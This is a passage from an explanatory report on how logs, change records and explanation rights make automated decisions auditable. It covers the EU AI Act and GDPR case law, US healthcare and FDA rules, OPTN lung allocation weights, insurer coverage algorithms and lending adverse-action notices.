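One answer is to decide which fields the logs will record before the system goes into use. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" with six questions, one for each condition and one about what happens when logs are missing. If the hospital required answers before buying the robot, it would learn about a missing approver field while it could still ask for one.

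An auditor may not be allowed to see the log. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected by intellectual property rules. They recommend contracts that let the buyer audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. Such contracts would help the hospital's inspector, but the visitor is not a party to them and would need a legal right of access or a regulator's help.

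There is little published evidence on how often such obstacles cause real audits to fail. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that researchers have described what should be traceable in algorithmic systems but have not mapped where traceability fails in a very large platform's working recommender.

The hardest objection to answer is that even a complete record achieves nothing unless someone has the power to act on it. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) accepts this, arguing that transparency is useful only insofar as it serves accountability to the people affected. Kroll and colleagues recount that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures below the rockets' design range, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. Facebook likewise kept counting angry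 reactions in its ranking for months after its own data scientists linked them to misinformation.

Record-keeping seems to have some effect by itself. Of the 100 professionals surveyed, 58 said it had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. But these are insiders' opinions, and they don't show that anyone outside the organisation received an answer or a remedy. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can become a ritual that gives the appearance of safety, and they treat its benefits as something researchers still need to test.

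Their more practical suggestion is to agree in advance what a finding will trigger. Large technology companies do this with an "error budget", which limits how unreliable a service may become before new features have to wait. Managers can usually override the limit, but they have to explain their decision afterwards. The hospital could decide that if collisions reach 45 in a month, urgent mode will go back to covering only blood until the committee has reviewed it. May's total of 52 would have triggered that review without any argument over whether the number was serious. However, a hospital that sets its own limit can also raise it. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with an organisation's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

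## European rules on logs and explanations across sectors

In the European Union, that outside commitment comes mainly from two laws. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The AI Act's rules on logs cover *high-risk* systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that certain regulated products depend on for safety. The duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Most of these duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

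Suppose an employer buys software to screen job applicants. The software scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for skills and for how long they are likely to stay, takes a weighted average, and rejects anyone below 65. With equal weights, an applicant with 80 for skills and 40 for expected stay averages 60 and is rejected. With weights of 0.7 for skills and 0.3 for expected stay, the same applicant would average 68 and get an interview.

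### What the running log has to record

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or a "substantial modification" of the system, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article does not mention objectives, weights, constraints, scores or rejected options. This is a little surprising, because the Act's definition of an AI system refers to "explicit or implicit objectives".

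Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition by the police. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list omits the similarity score, the threshold for a match, and any record of people who did not match. The lack of records on non-matches also hampered the fairness assessment in the British police case.

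A change of weights could still fall under Article 12 indirectly. If a higher weight on expected stay might make the software reject more young women, a record of the change would help identify a risk to fundamental rights, so the log should include it. But a provider could argue that weights are settings rather than events, and log only inputs, outputs and errors. The article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which doesn't clearly rule out either reading.

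*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation or oversight. For example, a recruiter meant to review every rejection may approve them all unread. This probably overstates the law, since Article 12 expressly requires the identity of human reviewers only for biometric systems. Recording the reviewer is still good advice, because an employer whose log omits the recruiter can't show that anyone reviewed a rejection.

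### What the technical documentation has to explain

The provider must state the optimisation target in the technical documentation, which it must write before selling the system and keep up to date. *Annex IV* requires the documentation to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. The provider of the screening software would have to name skills and expected stay as objectives. It would presumably have to explain the weights too, though the annex doesn't explicitly require their values.

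Annex IV also requires providers to document trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions they adopted to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. A provider that chose a less accurate model because recruiters could understand it better would have to document that choice. A preference for skilled applicants over loyal ones would appear only as part of the optimisation target, because it is not a choice about how to comply with the Act. The annex does not cover how the system made the trade-off for an individual applicant.

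This arrangement works reasonably well while the objectives stay fixed, because an investigator can look them up in the documentation if the log identifies the software version. It works less well if the objectives change after sale. The provider must update the documentation and describe relevant changes "made by the provider", but this wording doesn't clearly cover weights that the employer edits.

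Up-to-date documentation also would not show which version the employer had installed when the software rejected a particular applicant. The log therefore needs to identify the weights used for each decision, although no article expressly requires this.

The applicant has no right to see the Article 11 documentation, which is written for national authorities and the bodies that certify products. Under the 2026 regulation, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can request it from the authority that supervises the market.

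### Keeping logs for at least six months

*Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Providers have the same duty under Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Other laws, particularly data protection law with its rule of data minimisation, can change the period.

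Six months may be enough for many decision records, but it can be too short for change records. Suppose the provider last changed the weights on 1 January, and the employer deletes every log entry after six months. If the software rejects an applicant on 1 September, the employer will have the decision record but will have deleted the change record in July. The employer should keep each change record for as long as it keeps the record of any decision made with those weights.

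The phrase "under their control" also matters because an employer whose software runs on the provider's servers may hold no logs and will need a contract that gives it access to them.

Investigators may be able to stop companies from deleting records, because the 2026 regulation lets the EU's AI Office order them to retain any data and documents it needs to check compliance. This power covers AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, and most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. Screening software from a smaller company would normally come under national authorities.

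### When new objectives make a new system

A *substantial modification* is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial *conformity assessment*, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 3 of the Act sets out this definition, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* quotes it in full.

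| Change | Foreseen? | Effect | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills weight rises from 0.5 to 0.55, within a range that the provider tested and documented | Yes | None beyond what the provider tested | No |
| Skills weight rises to 0.7, outside that range, and tests find no loss of accuracy or fairness | No | None found | Probably not |
| Skills weight falls to 0.2, and the software rejects far more young women | No | Risk controls no longer adequate | Probably |
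| Employer uses the software to choose staff for redundancy | No | New purpose | Yes |

The second case is the least certain because Recital 128, part of the Act's introductory text, treats a system as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, while the definition requires that compliance "is affected". The definition should prevail because recitals only help to interpret the law. But the provider would still need test results from before and after the change to show that it did not affect compliance.

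After a substantial modification, the system must go through a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer continues to use it. Under *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore get approval for weights that move between 0.4 and 0.6, much as the hospital approved urgent mode before any nurse used it.

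The provider can rely on this exception only if it can show that the weights stayed within the range. Because small learned changes add up, the provider has to compare the current weights with those in the initial assessment.

The log may also determine who is legally responsible. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that deployers who modify a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations. An employer that sets the skills weight to 0.2 could become responsible for a conformity assessment it knows nothing about. In that case, the 2026 regulation requires the original provider to supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access. If nobody recorded who changed the weight, the employer and the provider could each blame the other.

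### Two rights to an explanation

*Article 86* of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer that bases a decision about them on the output of an Annex III system, other than one used for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken".

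The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. "You scored 60 and needed 65" would describe a main element of the rejected applicant's case but would be little help in challenging it. The applicant would be helped much more by knowing that expected length of stay counted as much as skills, and that the software estimated a short stay. The applicant could then dispute the estimate or ask whether selecting for length of stay was lawful.

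Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 15 of the GDPR provides a similar right, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. If hiring software rejects an applicant automatically, the applicant can use the GDPR. If a recruiter decides after reading the software's ranking, Article 86 may be the only one that applies. A decision record that shows what the recruiter did therefore helps establish which right the applicant has.

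Neither right would help the visitor the hospital robot bumped into. Delivery robots are not in Annex III, and the robot chose its route without using the visitor's personal data.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what the GDPR right requires. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes how a customer could not get a mobile phone contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria was negative. The customer asked how the assessment worked. According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian court found in a final ruling that the company had neither provided meaningful information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The customer asked another court to enforce that ruling, and this court asked the CJEU what the company had to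 do in practice.

The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data in producing the result (datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Sending the customer a complicated formula or an algorithm is therefore not enough (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*). The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The employer could tell the rejected job applicant, for example, that a skills score of 90 instead of 80 would have led to an interview.

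The words "actually applied" matter because the score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to the customer was good, while the assessment behind the refusal was negative. The disclosed score alone cannot show whether the company received new data in between, changed its weights, used a different scoring method for the phone operator, or made an incorrect disclosure.

The screening software could easily produce the same kind of gap. Suppose it rejects the applicant in March using equal weights, and the provider changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 in April. When the applicant asks for an explanation in May, the employer runs the application again, and it passes with a score of 68. An explanation based on this result would correctly describe the current procedure, but not the one that led to the rejection. To explain the rejection, the employer needs the March inputs, weights and software version,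 and it can be sure of them only if it saved them at the time.

The ruling does not expressly require companies to keep decision records. A company with a simple, unchanging formula could probably reconstruct its decisions from the inputs alone, if it kept them. A company whose system changes its weights probably could not comply without a record. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, which is difficult for a company that has lost the evidence.

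### Trade secrets

Companies often refuse to explain scores, claiming that their methods are trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that a country cannot settle the matter in advance by a general rule, as Austria had done by normally excluding access when it would endanger a trade secret.

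This gives companies another reason to keep separate decision records. If the weights for March exist only inside a large model file, a judge will struggle to decide which parts are sensitive. With a separate record, the judge could let the applicant see the two objectives and how they influenced the result while keeping the code confidential.

### When the duties begin

The 2026 regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Its official text confirms the new dates.

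| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Logging, retention and documentation duties for Annex III uses, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, 12 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older systems |

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in one of the postponed sections. The regulation also exempts high-risk systems placed on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts screening software already in use. An applicant who wants an explanation now would probably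 do better to rely on the GDPR.

The exemption also covers new copies of an old model, as long as its design stays the same. A change of objectives could end the exemption, because Annex IV treats the optimisation target as part of a system's design. A provider that wants to stay exempt therefore has a reason not to change its objectives, or not to disclose it if it does. To prove that nothing significant has changed, the provider would need a change log, which the Act does not yet require it to keep.

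The rules for the hospital robot will instead come through the EU's machinery law. The regulation removes machinery from the products that the AI Act covers directly, and directs the European Commission to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the Act's rules on logging, documentation and retention by providers. The provisions they must reflect do not include Article 26, so the robot's supplier might have to keep logs for six months while the hospital has no matching duty.

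### Two unfinished standards

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, which the EU has listed in its Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, each provider has to decide for itself which events are relevant under Article 12 and describe its solution in the technical documentation.

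Two standards particularly relevant to logs were still unfinished in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, describes common capabilities and requirements, and an information model, which is a shared description of what log entries contain and how they relate. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. As an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970 would need European adoption and a listing in the Official Journal before it could create a presumption of compliance with EU law.

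The new dates in the regulation apply whether or not the standards are ready, so providers that wait for the standards may have little time left to redesign their logs.

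## Requirements in healthcare

The AI Act's logging duties will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, but the United States has had rules on electronic health records and audit trails for decades. These older rules mostly do not cover algorithms, though organisations sometimes assume they do.

Suppose a hospital's software estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a scale from 0 to 100. It alerts a nurse when the score reaches 60. At 09:10 one patient scores 52, so the software sends no alert, and that afternoon the patient becomes dangerously ill.

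### Access logs, audit trails and decision records

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient data. The rule does not specify which fields a log must contain. Hospitals usually log who opened which chart and when, which helps them catch staff who look up a neighbour or a celebrity. If a hospital uses software to predict sepsis, the log might show that the software read a patient's chart at 09:10, but it need not contain the risk score.

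The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate rule, 21 CFR Part 11, for electronic records that its other regulations require, such as those from clinical trials and drug manufacturing. The rule does not cover most ordinary hospital charts. It requires a secure, time-stamped audit trail of operators' entries and actions that create, change or delete a record, and a change must not hide the earlier value. If the sepsis software were part of a clinical trial and a technician corrected a white cell count from 8 to 18 at 10:40, the trail would keep both numbers. Part 11 itself does not require the technician to give a reason or specify how software should record its own scoring.

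| Question | HIPAA access log | Part 11 audit trail | Decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who opened the chart at 09:15? | Yes | No | No |
| Who corrected the white cell count, and what was it before? | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| What did the patient score, on which inputs and software version? | No | No | Yes |
| Who set the alert threshold at 60? | No | Only if the setting is itself a covered record | Through its link to a change record |

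An investigator may need all three. The decision record would show that the software used a count of 8, and the audit trail would show that 8 was a mistake. If a replay with 18 gives a score of 66, the software worked as designed and the typing error prevented the alert. A hospital with only the two logs that the older rules describe could find the typing error but could not tell whether it had prevented the alert.

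### Approving changes to a device in advance

The FDA treats some medical software as a device, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker get future changes authorised in the original application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

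According to the 2024 text, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their impact. For each change, the maker must follow its own method and document the results in its quality system, the procedures that every device maker must maintain. The file should include what data the maker used for retraining, how the new version performed against the limits in the plan, and how users learned of the update. If a version misses a limit, the maker should record the failure and not release that version. This is unusually thorough, because most change logs omit abandoned changes. But the file stays with the maker, and a hospital looking into one patient's case would need to know which version was running that day to request the right part.

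The guidance has no category for a change of objective, but it expects planned changes to be specific, testable and within the device's intended use. A plan could not, for example, turn software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans into a tumour detector.

It is less clear whether a plan can cover a new alert threshold. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed. At the current threshold, the software finds 45 of them and raises 95 false alarms. At a lower threshold, it would find 47 and raise 190. Lowering the threshold therefore means accepting 95 more false alarms to find two more bleeds, which changes how the device trades missed bleeds against false alarms but not its purpose. A maker could probably include this change in a plan by naming the range of thresholds and setting limits for both missed bleeds and false alarms. If the maker promised only better performance, it would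 be unclear whether the lower threshold counted as better.

### Model cards for decision-support software

Developers of federally certified health-record software also have to disclose standard facts about the predictive tools they supply with it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the deadline as the end of 2024. The facts include a tool's output, its intended and unsuitable uses, its training and test data, and the dates of any revisions. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description from the screen. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 of these "source attributes" and calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the rule applies when the tool is part of the certified product.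 A hospital that builds its own sepsis score may therefore have no such description.

The requirement may not last. ONC, the federal health IT office that wrote it, has proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, one revision would "fully remove" what it calls the AI model card requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office's reasons are a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In August 2026 the change was still a proposal, and the requirement remained in the rules.

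Evidence that the cards help is lacking, but they had been compulsory for only about a year when the office proposed dropping them, which was too soon for most researchers to have measured any benefit. In its letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards with nutrition labels. The comparison also suggests their limits for an audit, because a label describes the product and not what happened to one person who used it. The hospital could learn from a model card that nobody had tested the sepsis score on children, but not that this patient scored 52.

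### How the United States ranks candidates for lungs

None of these rules requires a public record of how software weighs one patient's interests against another's, but lung transplantation has one. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national allocation rules, publishes its weights, its formulas and its reasons for changing them.

When a donor's lungs become available, software produces a *match run*, a ranked list of the candidates who could medically accept them. A local procurement organisation then offers the lungs to the candidates' hospitals in that order. GAO's *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says that the top candidate's hospital generally has an hour to answer and the next candidate's hospital has 30 minutes.

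Since March 2023, a composite score out of 100 has set the order. Software converts each fact about a candidate into a rating between 0 and 100%, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. For medical urgency, the rating depends on $d$, the number of days the candidate is expected to survive over the next year without a transplant:

$$\text{rating} = \frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}$$

A candidate expected to live 200 days gets a rating of 13.7%, and one expected to live 20 days gets 83%. The curve is steep because OPTN wanted to magnify the differences between the sickest candidates.

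OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* works through an example using the May 2026 weights, for a 69-year-old with blood type B who once donated an organ. The earlier scores below come from applying the older formulas to the same person, with totals calculated before rounding.

| Factor | Candidate | Weight, 2023 | Points, March 2023 | Points, October 2023 | Weight, May 2026 | Points, May 2026 |
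|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 200 days of the next 365 | 25 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 23.61 | 3.23 |
| Survival after a transplant | 1,270 days of the next 1,826 | 25 | 17.39 | 17.39 | 23.61 | 16.42 |
| Blood type | B | 5 | 0.24 | 2.24 | 4.72 | 2.11 |
| Antibodies | Rule out 51% of donors | 5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 4.72 | 0.45 |
| Height | 195 cm | 5 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 4.72 | 0.86 |
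| Under 18 when listed | No | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18.89 | 0 |
| Past organ donor | Yes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Distance from donor | 260 nautical miles | 10 | 8.63 | 8.63 | 15 | 12.89 |
| Total | | 100 | 36.08 | 38.07 | 100 | 40.69 |

The candidate's total rose by more than four points although nothing about the candidate changed. Everyone else's score changed too, so the increase does not mean an earlier transplant.

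### Why the blood-type points changed

People with blood type O can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors, so OPTN meant to give them extra points in its new lung allocation score. A simulation had predicted more transplants for type O candidates under the new score, but their share fell in the first three months. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) explains that the simulation had let patients receive lungs from any donor, regardless of blood type.

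The weight for blood type stayed at 5, but the original curve was so steep that type O candidates, who are incompatible with half of donors, received only 0.455 of those five points. In September 2023, after two weeks of public comment, OPTN rescaled the curve so that type O received all five. Type B rose from 0.2439 to 2.2382 points, which accounts for the two points that the candidate in the table gained. A change record with fields only for weights would omit this change, so it needs the rating formulas as well.

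OPTN found the error because it had recorded an expected effect and checked for that effect after three months. Its board approved the correction about six months after the score took effect, whereas Facebook took about three years to stop counting angry reactions.

### The 2026 change to distance

In November 2025, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and lower all the other weights proportionally. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026. The stated aim was to shorten journeys and reduce the number of hospitals near the top of each list, so that procurement organisations would follow the list more often.

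OPTN raised the weight on distance by half and also replaced the distance curve, so the effect of distance can increase by much more than half. Under the late-2023 formulas, a second candidate who matches the one in the table but is listed at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor would be 1.5 points behind. Under the 2026 formulas, the gap is 9.1 points, about six times as large. To close the gap through medical urgency alone, the distant candidate once needed an expected survival of about 168 days instead of 200, and now needs one of about 69 days.

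OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) contains most of what a change record should, including the old and new formulas, the authority for the change and its expected effect. The change expires after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently. Staff are to report results to the lung committee every month, broken down by blood type, height and other characteristics. The public OPTN page that invites comments is less clear, because it labels the 2023 weights "current" below a note that some of the changes are already in effect.

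Opponents can also use the record to challenge a decision. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected that modelling seen by the lung committee showed worse waiting-list mortality, particularly for patients who are hard to match, and asked for the reasons behind the decision. A *CHEST* study of the score, summarised by RT Magazine, likewise found that giving distance more weight ranks type O candidates lower, which works against the 2023 correction. These are predictions from models, and a faulty model misled OPTN in 2023, so the monthly results will be better evidence.

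### Organs that went out of sequence

The board changed the weights because procurement organisations were increasingly skipping people on the list, which OPTN calls *allocation out of sequence*. Staff enter a code for each candidate they pass over, and five of the codes, including "expedited placement" and "other", identify out-of-sequence allocations, according to OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*. Officials could therefore use the organisations' own entries to count these allocations.

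Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, reports that the rate of out-of-sequence organ allocation rose from about 1% in 2019 to 18% in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* gives a similar figure for 2024, 19% of deceased-donor transplants. There were 41,119 such transplants that year, so about 7,800 of them passed over someone higher on the waiting list.

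Some people in the field defend departing from the match list as a way to avoid wasting organs that many hospitals have refused. Match runs can be used to test this defense because they record how far down the list staff had gone before leaving it. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, describes a study of 15,602 kidneys in which the median position at which staff left the list fell from 393 to 28. By the end of the period, staff were often leaving the list long before hundreds of candidates had turned the kidney down. OPTN adds that more organs went unused as the practice spread, but this is weaker evidence against the defense because an increase in poor-quality organs could have caused both trends.

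The entries themselves were unreliable. In a December 2025 letter, HRSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that when a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup candidate, procurement staff typically change the first patient's "yes" to "no". The final data keep only the latest answer, so they show a refusal that never happened and hide the hospital's decision to switch. HRSA found other unexpected changes in the raw data, which kept earlier answers. Applying Part 11's rule that a change must not hide the earlier value to the match data would have prevented this problem.

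In response to these counts, the health department ordered OPTN to produce a remediation plan in February 2025, and in August it launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence cases, as HHS (2025) announced. The out-of-sequence rate in June 2025 was 15.2%, somewhat below the 2024 figure. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency also paused related work on continuous distribution, the method behind the lung score, and now produces compliance reports for all 55 procurement organisations. OPTN plans to require a documented reason whenever staff choose "other".

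It is less certain that the lung weights were part of the problem. HRSA found that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs rose after the 2023 score was introduced, but the practice had been growing across all organs since 2020. OPTN expects the new weights to reduce out-of-sequence allocation but not end it.

### Do explanations help clinicians?

The best-known experiment suggests that explanations help clinicians a little when the software is right and hardly at all when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from short case descriptions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with an explanation. Predictions from a deliberately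 biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with an explanation. The difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance.

The explanations were heat maps that marked the parts of a chest X-ray that influenced the model. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its map highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. Many clinicians still followed the model. A contrastive explanation, such as "this patient would not have received this diagnosis at 79", might have exposed the fault more clearly, but the experiment did not test one. It also used written cases, and clinicians on a busy ward might give explanations even less attention. The results give little indication of how useful the same information would be to an investigator with weeks to study a record.

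### Disputes over automated coverage decisions

American health insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for, and patients have challenged the results in court. The outcome of two disputes depends on whether a person or the software made the decision.

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described a system that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and procedures, and sent mismatches to company doctors to reject in batches. According to internal records, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Every claim had a doctor's name on it, so a log that recorded only the reviewer would have looked satisfactory, but the review times showed that nobody could have read the files. Cigna disputed the account and said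 that the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families who sued in 2023 allege that the company stopped paying for nursing care based on these estimates, against the advice of patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides staff and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed, because the insurance documents stated that clinical staff would make coverage decisions.

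The families also allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. Even if this is correct, it does not mean 90% of all denials were wrong, because very few patients appeal and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. The company's decision records would be better evidence. If payment nearly always stopped on the date the tool predicted, including for patients whose recovery had plainly slowed, the promise of a clinical decision would be hard to defend. The company's account would be much more credible if the dates often differed and reviewers had noted medical reasons.

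In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told private Medicare insurers that they may use an algorithm to assist with coverage decisions but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a similar individual assessment, allows only licensed professionals to decide medical necessity, and lets state regulators inspect the software. To check compliance with either rule, an inspector would need the patient facts that the reviewer saw, the software's recommendation, and the time between opening the file and signing the denial.

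## Requirements in finance

US lenders have had to give rejected applicants reasons since the 1970s, long before most lenders used machine learning. Trading firms also keep unusually detailed records, partly because regulators use them to look for market abuse. But very few lending or trading rules require a firm to record how its software weighed one aim against another.

### The reasons a lender owes

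Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. A lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A statement that the applicant did not reach the lender's minimum score is not specific enough.

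The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons in a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

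Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant scores 180.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | 5 | 95 | 25 |
| Debt compared with income | 40 | 60 | 20 | 55 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 42 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 27 | None | 25 | None |
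| Total | 180 | 202 | | 217 | |

A lender that gives two reasons would cite debt and length of credit history if it compares the applicant with those who barely passed, or payment history and debt if it compares the applicant with everyone who applied. With three reasons, both methods give the same list in a different order. The CFPB does not set a required number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help.

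The lender should therefore record which method it used and the averages it compared against. It may calculate those averages while developing the system or while using it, so an update could change the reasons people receive without changing any decisions.

The notice also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can just list "length of residence," even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The EU's top court required more than this in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

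The rule is stricter about constraints and human decisions. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give bankruptcy as the reason. If the score is borderline and a loan officer refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. Huynh and colleagues' simulated loan company did not record the officer's reasons. A US lender with the same gap in its records could not write a proper notice.

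Regulation B requires lenders to keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the notice of their decision for 25 months after notifying a consumer, or 12 months for most small-business applications. If software makes the decision alone, the lender may keep only the data entered into it. The rule does not expressly mention the model's version or weights, so a lender could keep every required record and still be unable to recalculate the score.

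### Which statements on algorithms still stand

Many machine-learning models don't assign points to each factor, so lenders have to estimate how much each one contributed. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give the reasons for an adverse decision even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the reasons listed there were not the real ones.

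Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the Maine Credit Union League's *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final" but that it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

The withdrawal had a limited effect because the rule that the circulars interpreted still applies. The official interpretation still requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and an appendix to the regulation contains a warning against ticking the closest reason on a form. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The withdrawal removed an explicit statement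 that complexity is no excuse, but the regulation contains no exception for complex models.

### Upstart's model and its alternatives

An accurate list of reasons does not show whether the lender could have used a fairer model. The most detailed public evidence on that question comes from Upstart, whose AI model approves and prices loans for banks and investors. The model uses applicants' education as well as their finances. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor.

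Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes tests in which the monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. If a lender approved 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, for example, the ratio would be 0.8. Any ratio below 0.90 that was unlikely to be due to chance triggered a search for a fairer model. Black applicants were the only group below that level.

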